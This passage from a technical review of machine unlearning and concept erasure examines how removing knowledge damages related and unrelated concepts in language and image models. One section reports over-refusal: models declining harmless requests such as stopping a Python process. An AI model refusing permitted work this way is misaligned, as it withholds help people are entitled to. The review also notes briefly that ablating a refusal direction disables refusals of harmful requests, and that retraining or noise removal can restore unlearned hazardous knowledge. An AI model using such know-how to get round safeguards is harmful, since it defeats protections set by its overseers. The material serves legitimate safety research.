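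DPO trains a model to prefer one answer to another, in this case invented descriptions of the person to true ones. It removed exactly as much of the target as gradient ascent did, but scores on the neighbors fell by 35.5 points, compared with 11.7 for gradient ascent. The model's score on TriviaQA, a test of general facts, also fell from 53.5 to 25.8. Jin and colleagues think that rewarding the model for inventing facts about one person encouraged it to invent facts about others. NPO lowered scores on the neighbors more than gradient ascent did, but it also removed more of the target, so these figures do not show which of the two is more precise.

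MMLU again missed nearly all of this, with a drop of at most 1.6 points.

Gradient ascent did not collapse in this test, probably because each model had to forget only one person. When Jin and colleagues used it to remove many people at once, the collapse began at 30 people. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports a collapse on the same benchmark with Llama 3.2, a later model in the same family. Gradient ascent cut the target score from 39.7 to 1.6, but perplexity rose from 12.9 to 976, which means the model could hardly predict text. NPO, limited to the same three layers, left perplexity at 12.9 but removed almost none of the target knowledge. The modest damage in Jin and colleagues' results therefore reflects their setup, and gradient ascent can do far more harm.

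### A harmless question in the wrong company

All the neighbor questions so far are about something close to the target. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested questions on any subject, placed in prompts that also touch on the target. In one test they put a WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and scored only the answer to the MMLU question. In another they inserted material related to the forget set into the MMLU question itself.

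| Method | MMLU alone | Related material inserted | WMDP question in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.4% | 51.5% | 29.4% |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5% | 46.5% | 24.6% |
| RA² | 56.6% | 55.7% | 43.0% |

RMU-LAT adds training against attempts to bring the target back. Ling and colleagues' own method, RA², pushes activations towards those of harmless text instead of in a random direction.

The RMU model could often answer the questions on their own, but its score fell 27 points, to little better than guessing, when a WMDP question came first. An extra question might lower any model's score, so unlearning may not explain the whole drop. However, RA² scored 13.6 points higher than RMU on the same prompts, so at least that much of the loss was avoidable.

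In the researchers' example, the RMU model correctly answered chlorophyll when asked which pigment makes plants green. When they added a preface with terms such as "biosecurity", it answered "This is a saaaa", although the preface did not change the question's meaning. People write prompts like this, for instance when a biology student asks about a dangerous virus and then about photosynthesis in the same conversation. Testing each question in a fresh conversation would miss the problem.

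Other recent work supports the older finding that the damage is worst near the target. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that gives extra protection to the kept examples most at risk. The pattern therefore holds on newer open models, although these are still small and date from 2024. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on the strongest commercial models because they would need access to the weights.

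### Why a chatbot might refuse to kill a Python process

Refusal training typically gives a chat model harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with useful answers. The model has to learn from these examples what separates the two groups. If most requests containing "kill" are harmful, the word becomes a useful clue, and the model may refuse to help a programmer who asks how to kill (stop) a Python process. A situation can have the same effect. A model that has learned to refuse requests about break-ins may also refuse someone locked out of their own house.

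The best-known early test for this problem is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 250 harmless prompts that can look unsafe, including the one about Python, and 200 harmful prompts. The harmful ones are needed because a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. Llama 2, Meta's chat model at the time, refused many of the harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues' later test of image generators has a similar design.

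There is a plausible explanation in representation space. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in a range of open chat models depends largely on a single direction:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Removing one direction from a model's activations mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. A harmless prompt containing an alarming word could therefore trigger a refusal if the word pushes the activations far enough along this direction.

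Suppose a model refuses any request whose component along this direction is above 5. A request for a poem might score 1, the Python question 6 and a request for help with a murder 9. Raising the limit to 7 would fix the Python question, but the model would also start answering harmful requests that score between 5 and 7. Real models don't have such a sharp limit, but the example shows why making a model refuse less often across the board is a poor remedy. It would be better to lower the Python question's score.

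Some unlearning methods are a kind of refusal training. In rejection tuning, one of the methods in RWKU, the developer generates questions about the target and trains the model to reply that it does not know. Xu and colleagues' method also rewards refusals on questions about the material to be forgotten, but it penalizes them on questions the model should still answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know" about the forget set sometimes gave the same reply to common-sense questions.

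Rejection tuning also appeared to do a lot of damage to neighbors in Jin and colleagues' tests. Llama 3's score on ordinary neighbor questions fell from 85.3 to 45.6, a much larger drop than with gradient ascent or NPO. In Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, the same method changed neither the target score nor the neighbor score by more than a point overall, apparently because the model had not learned to refuse.

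### Has the model lost the knowledge, or is it withholding it?

The two kinds of question in RWKU give a first clue. If a model has lost a fact, it should do worse whatever the format. If it has only learned to decline questions, it may still fill in a blank. These are the drops in Llama 3's scores on neighbors:

| Method | Ordinary questions | Fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 11.7 | 11.0 |
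| NPO | 15.4 | 19.6 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 36.4 |
| Rejection tuning | 39.7 | 8.7 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 38.8 | 30.6 |

After rejection tuning, the model lost nearly 40 points on questions but fewer than nine on fill-in-the-blank items, so it must still have had most of its knowledge about neighboring subjects. Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO, by contrast, lowered both scores by similar amounts, as one would expect if they had damaged the knowledge itself.

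But the last row shows that this test can mislead. In that method, the developer only prompts the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person. The weights are unchanged, so the model cannot have lost any knowledge, yet its score on blanks fell by 30.6 points. Bad answers in two formats therefore do not prove that the knowledge is gone, although a good answer in any format proves that it is still there.

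Researchers can score multiple-choice questions even when a model refuses to answer, by comparing the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D. Li and colleagues scored their tests this way, so refusals cannot explain the collapse in virology scores. The knowledge might still be present but blocked in some other way. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, RMU works largely by adding noise to the model's activations, and removing that noise restores much of the lost knowledge but not all of it.

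Researchers can also look for the knowledge inside the model by training a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the model's activations. When Li and colleagues did this for the WMDP questions after applying RMU, the classifier did only slightly better than chance in every layer. This is evidence that the model isn't merely refusing to answer, but a simple classifier can miss information that the activations encode in a more complicated form.

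A short period of retraining often reveals more. Li and colleagues used CUT to remove cybersecurity knowledge from a model, then trained it further, and its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. The result is hard to interpret because their text describes the new training material as harmless computing text, while the graph's caption describes it as the forget set. The knowledge had probably survived if the material was harmless, but the model may have learned the subject again if it was the forget set.

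To avoid that problem when testing neighbors, a researcher could split the neighbor facts into two halves, retrain the model briefly on one half, and test it on the other. If the model also recovered the second half, it must have kept those facts in some form. The researcher should give the same training to a similar model that had never known the facts, to show how many of the answers a model could work out from the first half alone. The facts should be harmless, such as who acted in which film, so that the test need not bring back anything dangerous.

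Shah, Hu and Le (2025) take a less direct approach in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*. They scored questions about Harry Potter and about US senators by how often the people and things in them appear together in the source texts. Before unlearning, models did better on questions with better-connected subjects, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, WHP, trains the model to continue prompts about the target with generic text, and it weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. The other method combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on a retain set, and it reversed the correlation, to between −0.14 and −0.25.

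Shah and colleagues conclude that WHP mostly suppresses the output, while gradient ascent disrupts the stored knowledge. If a method lowered all the scores evenly, the correlation should shrink towards zero but not change sign, so the reversal suggests that gradient ascent acts differently. However, the correlations after unlearning are weak, and they concern facts that the models were meant to forget, so they don't show whether neighbors follow the same pattern.

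In Jin and colleagues' examples, models usually refused after rejection tuning or an instruction in the prompt, but tended to give a wrong answer after gradient ascent, NPO or DPO. Users who are refused an answer to a harmless question know to ask again or look elsewhere, but they may not notice a wrong answer about a related subject.

Withheld knowledge should also be easier for a developer to restore, since the model only needs to learn when to answer. But the model probably also retains the knowledge it was meant to forget. After rejection tuning, Llama 3's score on ordinary questions about the forgotten person fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank questions fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. That may be acceptable if the aim is to keep a chatbot off a subject, but much less so if the aim is to make sure nobody can extract the information.

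## How far does the damage spread, and can it be predicted?

Damage is usually worst near the target concept, but it often reaches much further, and no single measure of distance fully accounts for it. A developer therefore can't rely on distance alone to work out beforehand which concepts to protect.

### An impact matrix for 25 concepts

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, built a test set called NetFive to map how erasing one concept affects others. It has 25 ImageNet concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group starts from one concept, such as the English springer, a breed of spaniel. The researchers found that concept's neighbors by how a classifier labeled the model's pictures, not by what the names mean. For example, they generated 500 pictures of English springers with Stable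 Diffusion and ran an image classifier on them. "Clumber spaniel" was among the classifier's top ten labels for 315 pictures and "Border collie" for only 39, so they ranked the Clumber spaniel as the closer neighbor.

The researchers then erased one concept at a time by training the model to treat its name like an empty prompt. After each erasure they generated 500 pictures of every concept and recorded how often the right label was among the classifier's five best guesses. The impact of erasing concept A on concept B is

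impact(A, B) = B's score before − B's score after erasing A

These differences form a matrix with a row for each erased concept and a column for each tested one. Most of the large values occur where the two concepts belong to the same group, a pattern Bui and colleagues call locality. Erasing the English springer sharply reduced the scores of the other four dogs but hardly changed those of most vehicles and buildings. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity also had little effect on most of the 25 concepts.

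The matrix is also asymmetric, meaning that erasing concept A can harm concept B much more than erasing B harms A. So a developer who has erased A without harming B can't assume that erasing B would leave A unharmed.

Oboes and bell cotes (small roof structures that hold bells) did not fit the pattern. The model drew them worse whatever the researchers erased, even a breed of dog. It had already drawn them poorly before any erasure, with scores of roughly 60%, compared with almost 100% for most of the others. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile concepts were bell cotes and projectors. A low score before erasure is therefore a warning sign on its own. It may also explain some of the asymmetry, since erasing garbage trucks can damage oboes even when erasing oboes doesn't damage garbage trucks.

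Counting an image as correct when the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses may make the damage look smaller and more local than it is. If the model starts drawing English setters that look a little like Clumber spaniels, "English setter" will probably still be among the five. When Bui and colleagues counted only the first guess, the groups stood out less clearly, and the oboe's score fell by more than 30 points after every erasure. The classifier's confidence in its labels also showed weak effects on distant concepts.

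### Is the damage confined to neighbors?

Damage is less confined to related concepts when a developer erases several concepts at once. In another test, Bui and colleagues took ten concepts that are easy to tell apart, including a fish, a church, a golf ball and a parachute, erased five of them together and checked the other five. The erased and kept concepts mostly had little in common, but the average score for the kept concepts fell from 97.6% in the original model to 72.8% with MACE, 56.1% with ESD and 49.5% with UCE.

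The researchers also erased all 25 NetFive concepts at once and tested 75 others, choosing 25 for their similarity to the targets and 50 as unrelated. UCE left a model that could draw almost none of them. The results for ESD are more informative:

| Kept concepts | Original | After ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs, foxes, wolves and hyenas | 100.0% | 94.4% |
| Similar vehicles | 100.0% | 79.4% |
| Other instruments | 98.8% | 33.4% |
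| Other buildings | 97.4% | 77.0% |
| Other devices | 92.0% | 21.6% |
| Unrelated concepts (average) | 96.3% | 77.5% |

Similar concepts lost 36 points on average and unrelated ones lost 19. Similar concepts were therefore damaged more, but about half of their loss also occurred in unrelated concepts. Similarity also doesn't explain the differences between groups. Chihuahuas, wolves and the other animals similar to the erased dogs lost less than 6 points, while furniture, one of the unrelated groups, lost 32.

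Saha and colleagues found broad losses even without erasing many concepts at once. In SEE, recognition of kept concepts fell by 25 points or more, though most of them were far from the target. These results probably differ from NetFive's largely because SEE uses more detailed prompts, while NetFive's prompts are only for a plain oboe. NetFive's confidence scores show weak effects on distant concepts, which fits this explanation, but nobody seems to have run the same altered models through both tests.

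How far the damage spreads also depends on the erasure method. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) compares several methods on 13 concepts, erasing one at a time and using the other 12 as controls. When Van Gogh was erased, gradient ascent and STEREO (a method designed to resist attempts to bring the target back) damaged pictures of churches and imitations of Picasso more than the other methods did. A church is much less closely related to Van Gogh than another painter is, so testing only close neighbors would miss some of the damage from these methods.

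### Distant damage in language models

Su and colleagues ran a larger experiment on language models. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, ten per topic. They then unlearned each set separately in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own earlier predictions with the unwanted words made less likely.

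The researchers found that gradient ascent raised Llama's perplexity 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4-fold on passages about the other nine topics. The order was the same in all six combinations of model and method, but the size of the increases varied widely. On the forget set, gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity almost 13-fold, while NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity by only 5% to 65% across the two models.

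To compare damage at different strengths of unlearning, Su and colleagues define a collateral damage ratio:

ratio = ln(perplexity after / before, on kept text) / ln(perplexity after / before, on the forget set)

The logarithm of the increase in perplexity is the extra prediction error per token, so the ratio compares the error added to kept text with the error added to the target. A ratio of 0 means no collateral damage, and a ratio of 1 means that the kept text suffered as much as the target. The average increases for gradient ascent on Llama give:

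- same topic: ln 3.8 / ln 5.2 = 1.34 / 1.65 = 0.81
- other topics: ln 2.4 / ln 5.2 = 0.88 / 1.65 = 0.53

Text on unrelated topics took about half as much damage as the text targeted for removal. Only about a third of the damage to same-topic text was specific to the topic.

The ratio is less reliable when a method removes very little. If perplexity rises by 5% on the forget set and 2% on kept text, the ratio is 0.41. If it rises by 3% on kept text instead, the ratio is 0.61, although one percentage point of perplexity hardly matters to a user.

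These figures may overstate how far the loss of knowledge spreads, for two reasons. Gradient ascent had no retain set to limit the damage, so it is close to a worst case. All the passages also came from the same Wikipedia collection, which has a distinctive style and unusual formatting, such as spaces before punctuation. Training a model to assign low probability to some of these passages could lower the probability of the rest, even without any loss of knowledge. Using news stories or conversations as the distant text would help separate this effect from real loss of knowledge.

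Su and colleagues also checked the gradient ascent results on Llama with multiple-choice questions written from the passages. From starting scores of about 60%, accuracy fell by 9.3 points for the forget sets, 3.6 for the same topic and 2.9 for other topics. The model had therefore lost some ability to answer questions as well as to predict Wikipedia prose. But the drop was only 0.7 points larger for the same topic than for other topics, a difference that may be due to chance. The results therefore confirm that damage reaches other topics but give little evidence that it is weaker there.

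### A finer scale of distance

Three levels of distance are too few to show where damage fades, so *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) ranks about 1,000 Wikipedia articles, from closely related to irrelevant, for each of 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions. For influenza B, the nearest articles are about other flu viruses, those around the hundredth place cover other groups of viruses, and those beyond the five-hundredth have nothing to do with biology. A language model wrote questions about each article.

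With most of the eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B, accuracy was lowest near the target and recovered with distance. With GradDiff and TAR, it stayed well below the original at every distance. TAR trains the model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, so adding a retain set does not guarantee that damage stays local.

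Performance changed most sharply between the original WMDP questions and questions about the closest articles, on which models did much better. Some of those articles cover material that a developer would also want to remove, so an unlearned model can keep too much of the target knowledge while losing harmless knowledge further away.

Rinberg and colleagues argue that the shape of the curve depends on the method rather than the model. If they are right, a developer could learn how damage from a method spreads by trying it on a cheaper model. Their evidence is encouraging but limited to two methods. ELM, which trains a model to answer as if it knew nothing about the subject, gave almost the same curve on four models, and RMU did so on two. The size of the damage may be harder to predict from another model, since Su and colleagues found that the same method had a much larger effect on Qwen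 than on Llama.

The curves probably exaggerate distant damage. Each altered model had unlearned the whole biology subject, so an article far from one target could be close to another. Rinberg and colleagues count such an article at both distances, and each question appears about eight times on average. Some of the apparent damage at a distance of 400 places may come from a different target five places away. Measuring each article's distance from its nearest target would remove this problem.

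### Predicting the damage before unlearning

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the collateral damage ratio before changing the model. For each pair of forget set and kept text, they computed 80 features from the passages alone, such as length, variety of vocabulary and similarity in meaning. To measure similarity, they used a small, separate language model to turn each passage into a vector. Once trained, the predictor needs no trial run on a new forget set, but training it requires many unlearning experiments with the same model and method.

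The researchers trained three kinds of regression on nine topics, leaving out one at a time to see how well the other eight predicted its damage. They kept the tenth topic for a final test. The table gives R², the share of the variation in damage that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Each row uses the regression that did best on the first nine topics, since a developer would have to choose one before seeing the final result.

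| Model and method | Nine topics, each left out in turn | Tenth topic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Even on an unseen topic, the features explained at least half of the variation. Predictions for UNDIAL held up best. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the simplest regression scored 0.75 on the tenth topic and the most complex scored 0.26, so a developer's choice of regression could matter as much as the features. The final test covers only one topic. The researchers separated the forget sets by topic but do not describe doing the same for the kept texts, so the regressions may have learned which kept texts are generally fragile.

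The most useful feature for predicting damage was the distance between the average vector of the forget set and that of the kept text. The regression predicted less damage when this distance was greater. Forget sets of long passages that resembled each other tended to do more harm. The variety and length of the kept texts had smaller effects.

A developer may only need to know which forget sets are riskiest, so the order of the predictions can matter more than their exact values. When Su and colleagues used only the average vectors, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage on Llama was 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. Using all the features raised the correlation to 0.54 for gradient ascent and 0.56 for NPO, but it barely changed for UNDIAL, at 0.59. But elsewhere they report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on the two models, apparently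 from the same kind of test. The predictor is clearly better than guessing, but these results don't establish how well it ranks forget sets by risk.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a check that companies can run on a model's internals before removing people or other entities on request. The company lists the entities it must preserve. For each request, a program looks for superposition, where the model stores two entities in overlapping patterns of activation. If a protected entity overlaps with one in the request, the program flags it and records the layers involved, so that the company can try to restore it afterwards. Unlike Su and colleagues' predictor, this method could find an overlap between two entities whose descriptions have nothing in common.

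### Which facts survive unlearning?

Shah and colleagues tried to predict a different outcome, namely which of the unwanted facts a model would still reveal. Their measure of entanglement comes from a network of people, places and things that appear together in the Harry Potter books or in Wikipedia articles about US senators. The score for a prompt is

entanglement = sum over the names in the prompt of (number of mentions × 0.85^steps)

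where "steps" is the number of links between a name and the nearest central figure. A prompt that mentions a central character once and somebody two links away once scores 1 + 0.85² = 1.72.

As described earlier, high scores were associated with better recall, but WHP weakened this link and gradient ascent reversed it. To test whether entanglement causes the difference, Shah and colleagues rewrote prompts to name more or fewer entities and retested the unlearned models.

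| Change to the prompt | Recall after WHP | Recall after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| More names | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| Fewer names | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

The researchers conclude that entanglement affects recall, but removing names from a prompt also removes clues. In one of their examples, a prompt listing Clinton, Obama, Biden and Kerry became "Several senators co-sponsored the climate legislation". The loss of clues could explain the results for WHP. It doesn't explain why extra clues made recall worse after gradient ascent, so that result is stronger evidence for their view.

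They also trained a predictor to estimate whether a model would recall a fact. On new prompts from the same subjects, it reached an AUC of up to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the predictor scores a randomly chosen fact that the model recalls higher than a randomly chosen one that it doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. A simpler version reached 0.69 when trained on Harry Potter and tested on senators, and 0.65 the other way round. The predictor's inputs also included whether a model had gone through unlearning and by which method, so some of its success came from the original models recalling more facts.

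This work concerns facts in the forget set, and the same pattern may not apply to neighboring facts. If it does, gradient ascent would put well-connected neighbors at the greatest risk, even though the original model was most accurate on them. In NetFive, by contrast, the most fragile concepts were those the original model drew worst. Measuring both connections and starting accuracy for neighboring facts could show whether language models differ from image models in this respect.

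### Which distance predicts damage best?

A developer could measure the distance between concepts using text vectors, the model's own activations or a human system of categories. No study seems to have compared all three on the same altered models, so any comparison has to draw on separate experiments.

Distances between text vectors are easy to compute and have the broadest support as a predictor of damage. Saha and colleagues, Su and colleagues, and Rinberg and colleagues all found that damage tended to fall as the distance between texts grew. Rinberg and colleagues also tested their distances by asking people which of two topics was closer to a third. People agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time when one topic was among the ten nearest and the other was far away, but no more often than chance when both were far away. Text distance can therefore sort concepts into broad bands,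 but the difference between 300th and 400th place means little.

Human categories are easier to understand but seem to be of little help in predicting how much damage to expect. Bui and colleagues chose the similar concepts in their 25-concept test partly from the ImageNet category tree. Although every group was similar to its targets by this standard, the losses ranged from under 6 points for animals to 70 for devices.

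The model's own activations are in principle the best basis for predicting which concepts will be damaged, because the later layers work with those activations and not with a separate program's measure of similarity. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, found support for this in image classifiers. They made a classifier of handwritten digits forget the digit 9, using either gradient ascent or random labels, and compared it with one trained from the start without any 9s. The closer a digit was to 9 in the original classifier's representation space, the more accuracy the classifier lost on that digit relative to the retrained one. Using a retrained classifier as the baseline excludes any loss that even perfect removal would cause.

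Classifiers are much simpler than image generators and chatbots, so this result may not apply to them. Each layer of a large model also has its own set of activations, and a developer would have to choose which to compare. For now, a developer could sensibly use text distance to make an initial list of neighbors, then add concepts that overlap inside the model and any that the original model already handles poorly. A random sample of distant concepts is still necessary, because several of the methods in this section damaged those too.

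### Why cosine similarity can mislead

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a garbage truck is as similar to an oboe as an oboe is to a garbage truck. But the damage in NetFive was not symmetric, so no symmetric measure could have predicted the whole matrix on its own. A predictor also needs information about each concept separately, such as its starting score.

Cosine similarity also ignores the length of vectors. For a simple linear model, Dolgova and Stich proved that gradient ascent on one example adds an error to each kept example that is roughly proportional to the square of their inner product:

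added error ∝ (length of kept vector × length of forgotten vector × cosine similarity)²

If two kept examples have the same cosine similarity to the forgotten one, but one's vector is twice as long as the other's, the error on the example with the longer vector increases four times as much.

Length may also help explain why, in one regression by Su and colleagues, the straight-line distance between average vectors had a coefficient about five times as large as cosine similarity did. If every passage has a vector of length 1, the average for a set of similar passages will have a length close to 1, while the average for a varied set will be shorter. Two averages that point in the same direction but have lengths of 0.9 and 0.4 have a cosine similarity of 1, the same as for identical sets, but the distance between them is 0.5. The distance therefore also depends on how varied each set is. The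 larger coefficient doesn't prove that cosine similarity would do badly alone, because the two measures overlap and a regression can divide the credit between them somewhat arbitrarily.

Comparing a kept concept with the average of the forgotten examples can miss a close relationship between them. Suppose the forget set contains two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a kept example is at (1, −1). The average of the forget set is (0.5, 0.5), and its cosine similarity to the kept example is 0. But the kept example is a combination of the two forgotten vectors, so changing the model's response to either one can affect it. Dolgova and Stich show that forgetting several examples in a linear model can affect only the part of a kept example that can be written as a combination of the forgotten vectors. In this case, comparing the kept example with each forgotten example separately would reveal the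 risk.

Finally, the vectors may reflect the wrong meaning of a word. Rinberg and colleagues found that the nearest articles to Agent Orange, the herbicide the US military used in Vietnam, included one about an album of the same name and one about blood oranges. Ranking the articles instead of using their cosine similarity does not fix this, and the same rank can mean different degrees of relevance depending on how much has been written about a subject. Wikipedia covers influenza so thoroughly that the 400th-nearest article may still be relevant, whereas for the Hadza people of Tanzania the 50th may be off the subject.

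## Why are related concepts damaged?

The best-supported explanation is that a model uses many of the same weights and features for related concepts, so a change aimed at one also affects the others. Simple algebra predicts this for a single layer, and a 2026 experiment on small language models found less damage when training had separated the subjects inside the model. The damage also depends on what the developer replaces the target concept with, on overlaps in the training data, and on how well the model had learned each concept.

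### One edit to one layer

A linear layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, W. Suppose the layer receives the vector c for the target concept, and a developer wants it to produce a new output v in place of the old one, Wc. The intended change is v − Wc. If D is the change to the weights, the developer can look for the D that minimizes

|(W + D)c − v|² + k|D|²

The first term is the remaining error on the target. The second adds up the squares of all the weight changes, and k sets how heavily they count. Setting the derivative to zero gives

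D(ccᵀ + kI) = (v − Wc)cᵀ

where cᵀ is c written as a row and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying cᵀ by the bracket only scales it by |c|² + k, so the smallest suitable edit is

D = (v − Wc)cᵀ / (|c|² + k)

The developer wanted to change one concept, but D acts on every vector that passes through the layer. For a neighbor with vector n, the output moves by

Dn = (v − Wc) × (c·n) / (|c|² + k)

where c·n is the inner product of the two vectors. If both have length 1 and k is small, the neighbor moves by its cosine similarity to the target times the intended change. At a similarity of 0.8, it moves 80% as far as the target, and in the same direction. At 0.2, it moves 20% as far.

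Raising k does not make the edit more selective. With k = 0.25, the target moves only 80% of the way to v, and the neighbor at 0.8 moves 64%. The neighbor still moves 0.8 times as far as the target, so raising k protects the neighbor only by removing less of the target.

The same reasoning applies to methods that train the model instead of solving an equation. A single training step on the target's error changes this layer by a multiple of (v − Wc)cᵀ, so it also changes the layer's output for each neighbor in proportion to that neighbor's similarity to the target.

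### The price of protecting one neighbor

The developer could instead require the neighbor's output to stay unchanged. The edit can then use only the part of the target's vector c that is perpendicular to the neighbor's vector n. The length of that part is the sine of the angle between c and n. Because it is shorter than c, the weight change must be 1/sin(angle) times as large to move the target just as far.

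Protecting a related concept requires a larger edit the more similar it is to the concept being avoided. The edit is only 1.02 times as large at a similarity of 0.2, 1.67 times as large at 0.8 (where the sine is 0.6), and about seven times as large at 0.99.

The larger edit can damage concepts that nobody thought to protect. This table shows how far each of four concepts in two dimensions moves, as a percentage of the intended change, when k is close to zero.

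| Concept | Vector | Simple edit | Neighbor protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Protected neighbor | (0.8, 0.6) | 80% | 0% |
| Unprotected neighbor | (0.8, −0.6) | 80% | 160% |
| Unrelated concept | (0, −1) | 0% | 133% |

The two neighbors are equally close to the target, but the unprotected one now moves twice as far as before. An unrelated concept that the simple edit did not move now moves further than the target itself.

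A two-dimensional picture exaggerates the problem, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions few concepts would lie so directly in the path of the edit. The concepts at risk share the features that distinguish the target from the protected neighbor. For example, an edit that must remove cats but leave tigers alone may have to act on features such as being a small house pet, which hamsters have too.

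### UCE's formula

UCE, the closed-form method from earlier sections, applies this idea to many concepts at once. According to *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, it looks for new weights W′ that minimize

sum over targets of |W′c − v|² + sum over preserved concepts of |W′p − Wp|²

Here p is the vector of a concept on the preserve list. For an artist, v can be the layer's old output for "art", and for nudity it is the old output for an empty prompt. The solution is

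W′ = (Σ vcᵀ + Σ Wppᵀ)(Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ)⁻¹

where the sums with c run over the targets and those with p over the preserved concepts.

The second bracket can be inverted only if the listed vectors span the whole space. UCE therefore adds a preserve term along every coordinate axis, which has the same effect as k in the simple edit. With no other preserve terms, the formula reduces to the simple edit, which the earlier image-editing method TIME already used. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a paper on a related erasure method, writes UCE's objective with this safeguard as a separate third term.

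UCE moves even the concepts on its preserve list. In the two-dimensional example with k = 0.1, the simple edit moves the target 91% of the way and each neighbor 73%. Adding the first neighbor to the preserve list reduces that neighbor's movement to 14% and the target's to 81%, but increases the unprotected neighbor's to 115%.

In practice, a long preserve list seems to help unlisted concepts too. UCE's developers erased ten artists and checked how much the pictures changed for 100 others who were neither erased nor on the preserve list. With at least 500 artists preserved, those pictures barely changed. This is consistent with the algebra, because a list that long probably covers most of the directions in which painters differ, so an unlisted painter is close to some combination of listed ones.

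Pictures matched everyday captions less well as more artists were erased. The score for this match was 31.3 for the original model, 30.1 with 100 artists erased and 21.1 with 500 erased. The developers drew the artists to erase and the artists to preserve from the same 1,000, so each added target also shortened the preserve list. Either change may have caused the sharp drop.

### What one layer leaves out

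A prompt usually contains several tokens, and the text encoder mixes information among their vectors, so the vector for "tiger" differs from sentence to sentence. When a target's name has several tokens, UCE aligns its last token with the last token of the substitute. A single cosine similarity between two names is therefore only a rough guide to what the edit does.

UCE also edits two matrices in each cross-attention layer. One produces "keys", which determine where in the picture a word has an effect, and the other produces "values", which determine what the word contributes there. The keys pass through a nonlinear function that sets each word's share of influence over each region of the picture. A small change in a key may have no effect, or it may make a different word the main influence on a region.

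The algebra predicts which concepts an edit will displace most, but not how much each picture will degrade. Later layers can shrink or amplify a displacement. If the output for "tiger" moves 20%, the picture may still show a good tiger, but if it moves 80%, the picture may be a blur or a rock with no tiger on it.

Some damage also has nothing to do with the prompt's vectors. In another test, UCE's developers erased ten easily distinguished classes one at a time, including churches, golf balls and parachutes, without a preserve list. Recognition of the other nine averaged 79.8%, slightly above the original 78.2%, as expected if the vectors had little in common. With the version of ESD that trains the layers outside cross-attention, recognition fell to 63.2%, even though that version erased the targets less thoroughly. Those layers help draw every image, so changing them to erase churches can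 also damage images of parachutes.

The algebra also applies to some edits of language models, because UCE's formula includes MEMIT, a method for editing facts in those models, as a special case. But language models also have many nonlinear layers, so only an experiment can show how much sharing matters in a whole model.

### Does entanglement cause the damage?

Entanglement is the degree to which two concepts share representations, pathways or parameters inside a model. For a long time, the evidence that it causes collateral damage was indirect. Xu and colleagues found that unlearning in a language model did the most damage to the retained examples closest to the forget set in representation space. Dolgova and Stich had found much the same in image classifiers. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) estimated that unlearning in Llama 2 7B was about 1.5 times as difficult when the forget and retain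 texts had similar meanings. Both language-model studies compared different texts, so something other than closeness could have caused the results.

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and unlearning methods the same and varied the model. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. They used selective gradient masking for a share of the training steps that ranged from none in one model to all in another. This technique steers what a model learns from biology articles into a small set of weights.

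Three measures of distance between the models' activations confirmed that more masking separated biology further from other subjects. The models formed two clusters, one with 40% masking or less and one with 60% or more, so the change was not smooth.

The researchers then made each model unlearn biology with three methods:

- weighted gradient ascent, which concentrates on the words the model predicts most confidently and also trains on retained text;
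- weight divergence regularization, which trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their starting values;
- RMU, the random-direction method described earlier.

The models were compared after their prediction error on biology had risen by 0.4 per token, which makes perplexity about 1.5 times as high. With weighted gradient ascent and with RMU, the model without masking had lost about four times as much ability on other subjects as the most separated models. With weight divergence regularization, it had lost about 1.3 times as much, and the margins of error overlapped.

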